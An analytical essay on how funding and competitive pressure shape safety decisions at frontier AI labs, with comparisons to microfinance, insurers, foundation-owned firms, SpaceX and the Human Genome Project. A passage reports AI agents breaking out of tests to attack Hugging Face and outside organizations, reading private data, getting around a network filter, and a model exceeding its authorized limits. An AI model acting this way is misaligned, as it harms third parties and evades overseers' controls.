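A lab that lost its funding would lose its influence in stages. It would immediately lose the power to decide how the world's most capable model is trained and when it is released. Neither Mistral nor any evaluator has that power. Apollo could advise Anthropic against releasing a model, but Anthropic made the decision. Researchers would probably leave next, once rivals offered more money, as happened at Thinking Machines. The lab could still propose norms and advise governments for years, as METR does on a tiny fraction of a frontier lab's budget.

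The main question is whether outsiders could evaluate frontier models if no frontier lab wanted them to. Apollo, METR and the UK institute have mostly depended on labs that chose to cooperate, which is a decent argument for having at least one safety-motivated lab at the frontier. It is a much weaker argument for having several, and a law guaranteeing evaluators access to every frontier model would weaken it further.

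## How financial pressure reaches decisions about safety

A safety-motivated lab at the frontier is useful only if it stays careful when that puts it at a disadvantage. The compromise claim is that the need for money will stop it from doing so. But a lab might also cut corners on safety because a rival is close behind, and it would face that pressure even if a donor paid all its bills. A better source of money would therefore relieve only the financial pressure.

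### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

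A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team loses when a rival wins. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that μ and e are both 1, and that neither team knows how capable anyone is. Both start at s = 0.8, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. In the half of cases where it wins, it also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster, which costs it 0.005. Cutting safety therefore pays. The other team reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting until the gain equals the cost. With n teams this happens at

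s = μ / (n × e) = 1 / (2 × 1) = 0.5

The chance of disaster is now 50%. Neither team is more likely to win than before, because both gave up the same amount of safety. If both had stayed completely safe, each could have expected a payoff of 0.5, but now each expects 0.25.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

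| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Risk goes up with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also goes up when teams learn about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble.

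More teams don't always increase the risk. If μ is 5 and e is 0.5, skill matters much more than cutting corners. If each team also knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is rarely weak.

Money can enter the model through e. A lab that would go bankrupt if it lost has a high e, and a lab with a patient donor has a lower one. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, but suppose that in the two-team example one lab has an e of 0.5 and its rival still has an e of 1. The lab then chooses a safety level of about 0.78 and the rival about 0.68. The rival is also more careful than before, because it wins more often and so has more to lose from recklessness. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 28%, and the careful lab's chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%. On these assumptions,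 easing the financial pressure on a single lab makes the race a lot safer but leaves a large risk from competition alone.

### What the model leaves out

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in the 2013 model, a team suffers no harm from its carelessness until the end, when any disaster hurts every team equally. Real labs release many models, and an accident with one can drive away customers and staff, or bring in regulators, long before anyone has won. *To regulate or not* (2019) analyzes a race in which careless developers move faster and save the cost of precautions, but bear the risk of an accident themselves. Risks that a lab bears itself give it a selfish reason to be careful.

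In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a formal demand for information about consumer protection, data privacy and the safety of its products. The Indian Express reports that the resulting scrutiny could require Anthropic to change how it develops, tests or releases its models.

But regulators and customers can punish a lab only for accidents that leave them able to do so. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if coming second is bad enough, a lab would not hold back from a risk of catastrophe even though it would suffer too. Waiting is normally worth more when a mistake would do more harm, but under that condition each player deploys early however large the shared disaster would be.

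*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing benefits the racer, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The second point is a fair criticism of the two-team example, where each team takes the other's choice as fixed. Real labs can watch each other and respond. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised the same within days.

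### Promises that gave way

The best-known case of a lab's safety work losing out is OpenAI's Superalignment team, set up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

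Keeping the promise would fairly quickly have required only a small share of OpenAI's computing capacity. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips, and a fifth of those would have been just over 1% of its capacity two years later. In 2023 and 2024, however, chips were scarce, and OpenAI needed the same ones to run ChatGPT for its customers.

Anthropic has the same conflict. According to The Indian Express, its draft prospectus says that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers. About 6% of Anthropic's research and development computing went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of a fixed stock of chips.

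Some labs' safety policies have also allowed them to change their safeguards in response to rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a dangerous model. In an April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to announce any such change and to make it only if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival was already creating the danger, its own models would add little risk.

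Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the original policy's pledge to pause training if safeguards were not ready for a more powerful model. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were racing ahead.

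This is close to what the race model predicts when every lab knows the others' capabilities. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by e, so a lab can be cautious only to the extent that it is ahead. Lack of money is a poor explanation for the change, because Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in the same month.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

The evidence on the other side is mostly from the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke out and attacked Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's investigation. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations during badly configured tests. In exercises lasting 10 to 34 hours, four Anthropic models got into outside systems without permission, and one collected credentials and read a person's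 private information.

Both labs held back some of their work, and more decisions of this kind followed:

| Decision | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspended some hacking tests and riskier training environments | Accident | Several weeks |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning meant for models it was about to release | Accident | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI paused most other work in which its best models use tools | Accident | From September, until it has better safeguards |
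| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own tests | No new date |
| OpenAI put off listing its shares | Altman cited safety, but markets were also falling | Until 2027 |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | Its own decision | At least six weeks |

No regulator appears to have ordered any of these steps. Three of them followed accidents, so they show that labs react to embarrassment and danger, which is consistent with the compromise claim. The Press Trust of India reported that the September pause came after an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

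The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before the public could use the model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so this safety problem would also have annoyed customers.

OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026 is the weakest case. Saini and Wang (2026), in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that Altman ruled out a 2026 listing because of safety concerns and called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". They also report that volatile markets had led other companies to postpone offerings. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives a more ordinary reason for waiting, that OpenAI wanted to see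 how the market received Anthropic. It's hard to see why a risk of extinction by 2030 would rule out a listing only until the first half of 2027.

Anthropic's delay to its next model came closest to a real sacrifice, because no accident forced it. On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical staff were moving from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and it may extend the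 training delay in January.

The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect a new model from theft. This was probably the same delay, so counting it as two sacrifices would be a mistake.

### What restraint cost

OpenAI's pauses had little visible effect on its results. Its revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter, slightly faster than Anthropic's, even though the quarter included both pauses. Assuming again that half of OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget goes on research and development, idling all of those chips for two weeks would have wasted about $1 billion. OpenAI paused only part of that work, so it must have lost less, and it could presumably have used some of the chips for something else.

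The shelved model could turn out to be more expensive, because its cost would not appear until the fourth quarter or later. OpenAI struggled to raise money that autumn, but investors complained to reporters about its losses and unclear revenue figures rather than its caution. Postponing the listing may have cost OpenAI more than any of the pauses, since Anthropic raised $117.6 billion from its listing and share placement, though OpenAI might have raised much less in the same market.

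Amodei has called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic has published no figure, but its recent growth gives a rough upper limit. Its sales depend heavily on new models, and Yeni Safak reports that over 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Its run rate rose by $10 billion in October. If the training delay stopped that growth for six weeks and Anthropic never made up the difference, its run rate would stay about $14 billion lower. Over a year, it would lose $14 billion in revenue, or about 10% of what it would earn if its run rate kept rising by $10 billion a month. The loss from the training delay is probably smaller, because the current models are still on sale. The pause in releases has no end date and could cost more.

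Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, having fallen below their $83 offer price the week before (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). This is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders make this kind of caution impossible, because it covers only one morning's trading and some buyers may have been reacting to something else.

The delay also weakened Anthropic's position against its rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a third of the four-month gap between the best closed models and the best open ones. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last one ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

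Anthropic lost customers over another decision earlier in 2026, when it refused a Trump administration request to remove guardrails from its models. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the Pentagon named the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused because of its own rules, despite pressure from a very powerful customer. The money at stake was fairly small, since the Pentagon contract was worth only $200 million over two years.

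### What Amodei would do alone

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the problem much as Armstrong and colleagues do. He wrote in September that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks worse, and that labs must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had started to speed up the building of better AI, known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

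Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei thought the other two needed other labs or governments, and that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. In the meantime, he wanted labs to set voluntary standards together, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

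Anthropic stated the same limits to investors in its prospectus, as Mowshowitz points out. It also warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to rivals without similar ones. But the prospectus also disclosed what was probably the delay to its next model, so Anthropic was already doing slightly more on its own than its stated position implied. It was also doing more than its February policy required, since it could hardly claim a significant lead over OpenAI and Google.

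In his November essay, Amodei says that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants Congress to require every lab to wait 60 to 90 days, with a regulator able to extend the period. Anthropic is therefore accepting on its own about a sixth to a quarter of the wait he thinks the law should impose. The difference may be partly because he calls the 14 days an experiment, but competition is the obvious explanation for most of it.

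In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days after each generation of Claude so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes, optimistically, that it would take six more generations to reach dangerous levels once AI is improving itself. The 14-day waits would then total 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law would total about a year to a year and a half.

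Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs are letting evaluators in but not giving them full employee-like access, partly because the labs have trade secrets to protect. If he is right, competition has weakened even the promise about evaluators, the step that Anthropic thought it could take alone.

Amodei still thinks competition can be made to work for safety. He tells people who accept a job at Anthropic to let the companies they turned down know which of its safety practices attracted them. He says other companies nearly always become more interested in a practice once a few candidates do this. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates may praise the practice just to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Amodei also admits that the approach works better for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

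### Whether the appeals are self-serving

Anthropic published its September essay while preparing to sell shares. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took it for a marketing ploy ahead of the listing, although he takes Amodei's worries at face value. Quartz had interpreted an essay Amodei published in January 2026 as partly "a positioning statement". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic and xAI were raising money for bigger models while their leaders called for restraint.

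Another criticism is that the rules Amodei wants would protect Anthropic from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that only companies with large legal teams can cope with such rules, so the leading labs would end up writing them and keeping everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but not the officials who would control it. China's state-run Global Times similarly claimed that the plan would hold back Chinese labs through "regulatory monopolies".

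Anthropic does have the interests that these criticisms describe. A limit on the pace of progress would help it by making the frontier cheaper, and a freeze would be easier for a lab with a popular product to withstand than for a start-up. But self-interest doesn't make the warning false, and a lab that cared only about its listing could have told investors something less risky than that its technology might be catastrophic. The training delay is the best evidence that Amodei means what he says, because it held back Anthropic's own next model. However, Anthropic had probably decided on the delay before the listing, when a reputation for caution could still help to sell shares, and the shares rose when he announced it.

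### Rivals, investors and contracts

Competitive pressure would remain even if a donor gave Anthropic all the money it needed, with no conditions. Anthropic could then lose customers without risking bankruptcy, and its staff would not be watching a share price. But a six-week delay would still give Google and OpenAI more time to overtake it, and it would lose some of the influence it says it was founded to have.

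The labs' own explanations are nearly all about this competitive pressure. OpenAI's clause depends on what another developer releases, and Anthropic cited competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause. Companies have a reason to prefer this explanation, since blaming rivals sounds better than blaming investors. But Google's behavior supports it. Google can fund its models from its other businesses and doesn't need to persuade venture investors every few months, yet it released four frontier models while Anthropic was holding back. Google does have shareholders, so it isn't a perfect example of a lab without financial pressure.

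Customers, suppliers and investors add to the competitive pressure. The Superalignment team seems to have lost its chips mainly to OpenAI's products. Anthropic's sales depend on releasing new models every few months, and it has about $70 billion of commitments falling due within a year. These obligations increase what a lab loses by coming second, which is what e measures in the race model. Fixed bills don't require a lab to skip a safety test, but they leave it poorer if the test takes too long, so they matter most when the lab is short of cash.

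Anthropic was in no financial difficulty when it delayed its next model, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would do under strain. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger test, because OpenAI was expecting to burn $45 billion in 2026 and was trying to raise money at the time. In the same months it cut prices and pushed further into advertising. Its need for money seems to have affected how it sold its existing models more than whether it released the new one, although it has not had to hold a model back for as long as a year.

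## Mission-driven organizations in other capital-intensive industries

OpenAI is about eleven years old and Anthropic is five, so both are too young to show how money affects a lab's purpose in the long run. Other mission-driven organizations have also needed more capital than their founders or donors could supply, some for decades. They differ from frontier labs in three main ways. A rocket design or a drug patent earns money for years, whereas the price of a given level of AI capability falls five- to tenfold a year. Few of their budgets have tripled in a year, as Anthropic's computing bill did in 2025. Most of the harm they can do falls on customers and shareholders, while an AI disaster could hurt people who had never used the product.

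### Microfinance and the case for growth

Microfinance institutions lend small sums to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Compartamos started in Mexico in 1990 as a nonprofit funded by grants, some of them from CGAP, a donor group that promotes financial services for the poor. To grow faster, the nonprofit and other investors formed a regulated finance company that could take commercial money, according to CGAP (2007). Rosenberg (2010), a consultant to CGAP, traces the later trouble to this step. Any surplus had previously gone back into development work, but now some of it belonged to private owners.

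On 20 April 2007 the owners of Compartamos sold 30% of the bank on the stock market. Investors asked for 13 times as many shares as were on offer, and the price rose 22% on the first day. Mainstream fund managers bought most of the shares. The bank received nothing from the sale because the shares came from its existing owners.

*Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance* (Salmon, 2007) reports that Compartamos's borrowers were paying more than 100% a year in interest, and that the bank's return on equity (its profit relative to the owners' money in it) was above 50%. Small loans are expensive to manage, and the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, puts the cost at about $152 a year per client, or 34% of the average $450 loan. A rate above 100% therefore left a wide margin, even after bad debts and the bank's own borrowing costs. Compartamos defended its profits by saying they let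 it reach many more poor people, far sooner, than it could have as a charity.

Investors had not forced these rates on an unwilling charity. *What Would Leland Stanford Do* (2007) lists the owners at the time of the sale:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| The original nonprofit | 39.2% |
| ACCION, an American microfinance nonprofit | 18.1% |
| International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank | 10.6% |
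| Directors and managers | 23.7% |
| Other private investors | 8.5% |

Organizations with a development purpose therefore held about 68% of the shares and could have insisted on cheaper loans. They may have believed the argument for growth, and they also stood to make a lot of money for their other work. Ashta and Hudon conclude in *To whom should we be fair?* (2009) that fairness to one group of the bank's stakeholders often came at the expense of another.

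The case is a warning for Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation, because formal control doesn't protect a mission once the people who hold that control accept a commercial argument. The comparison is weaker on competition. Compartamos could probably have grown at half the speed and still had a sound business, since loans, unlike AI models, don't become obsolete when a rival offers a better one.

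SKS, an Indian microfinance lender, went public in the summer of 2010. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on microfinance, had objected that April to its plan to raise about $250 million, according to Devex's *The Truth on Microfinance Initial Public Offerings (IPO), Interest Rates and Profits*. CGAP's *IPO Represents a Critical Transition for Microfinance* presented the listing as proof that such lenders could raise money on the stock market. It also said microfinance reached only 100 to 150 million people, while 2.7 billion had no access to formal financial services.

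In October 2010 the state of Andhra Pradesh, where SKS had its headquarters, restricted microfinance lenders after reports of suicides among indebted borrowers. Repayments in the state collapsed, and SKS's shares lost most of their value over roughly the next year. Several lenders had been competing for the same villages, so SKS could not have prevented the excess lending by holding back alone. AI labs make a similar argument about slowing down alone. But the harm in Andhra Pradesh was local and visible, and the state could act within weeks.

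### Measuring mission drift

Compartamos and SKS attracted attention because they were extreme cases. Researchers have also looked across the microfinance industry for mission drift, in which an organization's conduct gradually moves away from its founding purpose. They usually measure it by average loan size, because poorer people borrow less.

Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, used 11 years of data on rated lenders in many countries to check whether average loans were growing and whether lenders were moving from group loans to individual ones, from the countryside to cities, and away from women. Across the industry, the average loan had not grown, and lenders had not shifted toward individual loans or urban customers. But lenders whose average profit or costs rose tended to make larger loans, according to a statistical method meant to separate the effect of profit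 on loan size from the reverse effect. Both findings can hold if lenders were becoming more profitable and cheaper to run at the same time, since the effects on loan size would partly cancel out. Mersland and Strøm recommended that lenders pay more attention to cutting costs.

*Financial Performance and Outreach* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2007) studies 124 lenders in 49 countries. It finds that a lender could make a profit while serving poor people, but that those lending to individuals tended to serve better-off customers as they grew.

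Loan size is an imperfect measure of a lender's commitment to its mission. The average can rise because old customers have prospered, or because the lender makes some large loans to pay for the small ones. Loan size can also miss a serious problem. Compartamos's $450 loans look faithful to its mission if one ignores their high cost to borrowers. Simple measures of AI labs have the same weakness. About 6% of Anthropic's research and development computing went to safety in the week it reported, but a lab could raise that share every year and still release a dangerous model too early.

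### Nonprofit insurers that became companies

Blue Cross plans give better statistical evidence on the effects of ownership, because they were similar nonprofits and only some became for-profit companies. They sold health insurance across the United States, and *The Impact of Blue Cross Conversions* (Hall and Conover, 2003) describes them as the largest health insurer in almost every state. From the 1990s several converted, generally arguing that they needed to raise money on the stock market to modernize and expand.

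States often required nonprofit health plans that became for-profit to give the value they had built up to charity. When Blue Cross of California converted in 1996, it funded two new health foundations with a total of about $3 billion. The foundations could spend that money on health but did not keep lasting control of the insurer. By this standard, the two attorneys general secured good terms from OpenAI in 2025, because its Foundation kept both a large stake and the right to appoint the directors.

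Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, studied conversions to for-profit status in 11 states, covering 28 local markets. An earlier version, written with Subramaniam Ramanarayanan, used data on employers' plans from 1997 to 2009, according to The Incidental Economist's *For vs not for profit insurers*. It found no significant effect on average premiums. But where the converting plan had a large market share, premiums rose, and Dafny found that rival plans raised theirs too. More families in those markets also enrolled in Medicaid, the public program for low-income people, apparently because some had given up private insurance, so taxpayers paid part of the cost. The American Hospital Association notes her caution that nobody has properly studied the effects on quality and innovation.

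If AI follows the same pattern, investors' ownership will matter most when customers have few alternatives. Several labs now sell similar models, but Amodei expects only three or four companies to remain in the business. The comparison does not extend to the type of harm. An insurer that becomes greedier raises its premiums, and researchers can measure the increase afterward. There may be no equivalent sign that a lab has become careless with a dangerous model.

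A change of purpose can also come before a change of legal form. The Abell Foundation, a Baltimore charity, reported in *Blue Cross Conversion* that CareFirst, Maryland's nonprofit Blue Cross plan, had gradually backed away from its role as the insurer of last resort while looking for a for-profit buyer. In 2003 the state's insurance commissioner blocked its sale to WellPoint, which had come out of the California conversion. CareFirst was still a nonprofit when it changed its behavior, much as OpenAI was still capping its investors' profits when it began to charge for ChatGPT.

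### Companies that foundations own

Northern Europe has a long tradition of foundations that own businesses. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) describes such a foundation as a private institution with no owners or members, which the founder can't take back. Its profits can go only to charity or back into the business. Carlsberg and the German engineering company Robert Bosch both have a foundation like this as an owner.

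The best-known example today is Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds a little over a quarter of the shares but about three-quarters of the votes, because most of its shares carry ten times as many votes as ordinary ones. In general, an owner whose shares carry v votes each keeps a majority as long as its part of the company, f, satisfies

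f > 1 / (v + 1)

If a foundation's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a foundation that starts with the whole company can sell more than nine-tenths of it and still appoint the board, because it needs only about 9% of the stock for a majority of the votes. Anthropic and OpenAI went further. Anthropic gave its trust, and OpenAI gave its Foundation, special shares whose power doesn't shrink as the company sells more stock.

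Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared Danish companies by type of owner. Foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and scored higher on an index of long-term behavior. They also survive five times longer than other types of company, according to *Industrial foundations live forever*, a Copenhagen Business School news item about the same research project. Foundation ownership does not seem to hurt financial performance much, since Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners did no worse than others.

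Some of that longevity probably comes from selection, because founders tend to leave successful companies to foundations, and a company that has already lasted decades is likely to last longer. The research also had sponsors with a stake in the findings. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped pay for it.

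It is also unclear whether long life is the right goal for a safety-motivated lab. The working paper *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* explains that a foundation's charter obliges it to keep the company and ensure it survives. A lab that exists to make AI safe might have to risk its survival by refusing to release a model. The low borrowing is also hard to copy. A patent protects a new drug for up to 20 years, which gives a company time to fund its growth from profits. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to spend about $900 billion on capacity to train and serve models that customers may drop within a year.

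Novo Nordisk also shows that a foundation can be impatient. In October 2025, when the company was losing customers to its American rival Eli Lilly, its chair and six other directors announced they would leave after a dispute with the foundation over how quickly to change the board. The foundation's chair replaced the departing company chair. The foundation's control worked as designed, and the foundation used it to respond faster to competition.

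### SpaceX and the wait for Mars

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 with the aim of settling Mars. In early 2012 he suggested that it might go public the next year, according to SpaceNews. But in June 2013 he wrote that it could do so only when its Mars transporter was "flying regularly" (The Next Web, *Elon Musk responds to SpaceX IPO rumor*, 2013). The next day he told staff in an email that going public might make SpaceX less likely to reach its goal, and mentioned his experience running two public companies, Tesla and SolarCity. He added that he was open to reconsidering (reprinted in GuruFocus, *I am a better investor because I am a businessman*).

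SpaceX stayed private for another 13 years. It arranged regular sales in which employees and other shareholders could sell their stock, so they didn't need a listing to get their money out. In its fifth year of service, 2025, its satellite internet business, Starlink, made most of the company's money. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its preliminary prospectus, gives these results for 2025:

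| Division | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted EBITDA | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets and spacecraft | $4.1 billion | –$0.7 billion | $0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Connectivity, mostly Starlink | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $7.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| AI | $3.2 billion | –$6.4 billion | –$1.2 billion | $12.7 billion |

Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, the declining value of equipment and some other items, so it roughly indicates the cash a business generates. Rockets and Starlink together generated $7.8 billion and spent $8.0 billion on equipment, so they roughly covered that spending before interest, tax and a large purchase of radio spectrum. The AI division, which SpaceX acquired with xAI in February 2026, fell about $14 billion short.

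The AI division's capital spending had risen from $463 million in 2023 to $12.7 billion in 2025, a 27-fold increase, while spending on everything else had doubled. In the first quarter of 2026, AI took 76% of all capital spending. The listing therefore fits the capital argument well. A company with a profitable business and a founder who had ruled out listing for years went public four months after it acquired a frontier lab. ISS Tracker's *SpaceX executive confirms interest in an IPO* quotes Musk agreeing that the listing was connected to plans for data centers in orbit. SpaceX put AI computing first when it told investors how it would use the money. It expected to receive about $74.4 billion, enough for four and a half quarters of AI capital spending at the rate of late 2026.

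Musk gave up very little control. He holds 82.4% of the votes because most of his shares carry ten votes each. If he sold none of them, SpaceX could issue another 41.7 billion single-vote shares before he lost his majority. At the listing price of $135, selling those shares would raise $5.6 trillion, so SpaceX is unlikely ever to need enough capital to threaten his majority.

SpaceX still says its mission is to make life multiplanetary, but its prospectus adds a "truth-seeking artificial intelligence" to the plan. Musk received one billion restricted shares that he can keep only if a permanent colony of at least a million people exists on Mars and the company reaches set market values. Fortune (2026) puts the highest of these values at $7.5 trillion and says the shares could be worth $600 billion or more. The deal is an unusual attempt to reward a founder for achieving a mission. But Musk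 has to meet both conditions, so a colony that investors disliked might earn him nothing.

Investors have worried that Musk will care too much about Mars. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*, thinks Starlink's profits may go to Mars instead of to shareholders. New Space Economy's *What Risks Did SpaceX Disclose in Its IPO Documentation* (2026) notes that a rocket that works five years late can be an engineering success and still disappoint people who paid for early growth. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (2026) argues that even investors who admire Musk should worry about how few constraints he faces.

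A founder with that much power can protect a mission from shareholders but can also decide what the mission is. Anthropic spreads the same kind of power among seven founders and a trust, so no single person could redirect the company as easily. SpaceX also had a longer-lasting product than any frontier lab has. Its Falcon 9 rocket first flew in 2010 and was still in service in 2026, so the company could spend years on the next rocket while the old one earned money.

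### Public science against a private rival

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, was a publicly funded effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon called Celera, that would finish the same work in three years for $300 million, according to a textbook from Macmillan. That was much less than the public project was spending, and the public project's leaders feared that Congress would stop funding it.

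The public funders spent more instead. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, raised the Sanger Centre's target from a sixth of the genome to a third, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* (1998) reported that project leaders brought their deadline forward from 2005 to 2003 and promised a "working draft" by the end of 2001. A few months later they moved the schedule up again and gave $81.6 million to three American centers, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule*. The two teams announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000.

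Competition changed the Human Genome Project's standards even though its public funding was secure. Its scientists had refused to release data until the quality was high, but then they agreed to publish a draft of moderate precision. In Time's *Racing To Map Our DNA*, Mark Guyer of the US genome institute admits that this "would not have happened had it not been for the Celera announcement". The change did little harm, because scientists could use the draft immediately and correct it later. A lab that lowered its standards for a dangerous model might not be able to correct the mistake later.

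The project did keep its rule that everyone should be able to see the data within 24 hours, whereas Celera's business depended on restricting access. The rule mattered because the genes Celera had protected attracted 20% to 30% less later research and product development, according to *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013). In March 1999, Celera said that it didn't matter who finished first, according to BioCentury's *Celera declares the sequencing race irrelevant* (1999). It later turned to developing drugs and in 2005 put its sequence in a public database.

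Having funders in two countries helped the public Human Genome Project. John Sulston, who ran the Sanger Centre, feared that Celera's supporters in Congress could have suppressed the American agency's views if the project had been purely domestic (*The Common Thread*, 2002). In Pfeffer and Salancik's theory, a second funder reduces the power of the first. The Wellcome Trust, the British funder, was particularly hard to pressure because it had sold its shares in the Wellcome drug company, which it once owned, and could spend the proceeds as it liked.

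The Human Genome Project is the best evidence against the capital argument's third premise, that only investors and customers will pay. Governments and a charity matched a private rival and finished the work. But the project cost the public only about $3 billion over 13 years, and then ended. Anthropic spent more than three times as much on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and the models it trained will need replacing. A government that wanted to match a leading lab would have to pay tens of billions of dollars a year, and the amount would keep growing.

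### Control, revenue and the timing of a listing

Founders and mission-minded owners usually raised money without handing control to investors. Compartamos's original owners kept 70% of the bank, and Musk and the Novo Nordisk Foundation kept large majorities of the votes. But Compartamos's owners then charged very high interest, Musk bought an AI company, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation pushed for faster commercial change. Control rights determine who makes decisions, but a charter can also limit those decisions, as the Danish ones do by requiring the foundation to keep the company. For the same reason, the OpenAI Foundation's specific power to stop a model's release is more useful than a general duty to benefit humanity, provided that its directors are willing to use it.

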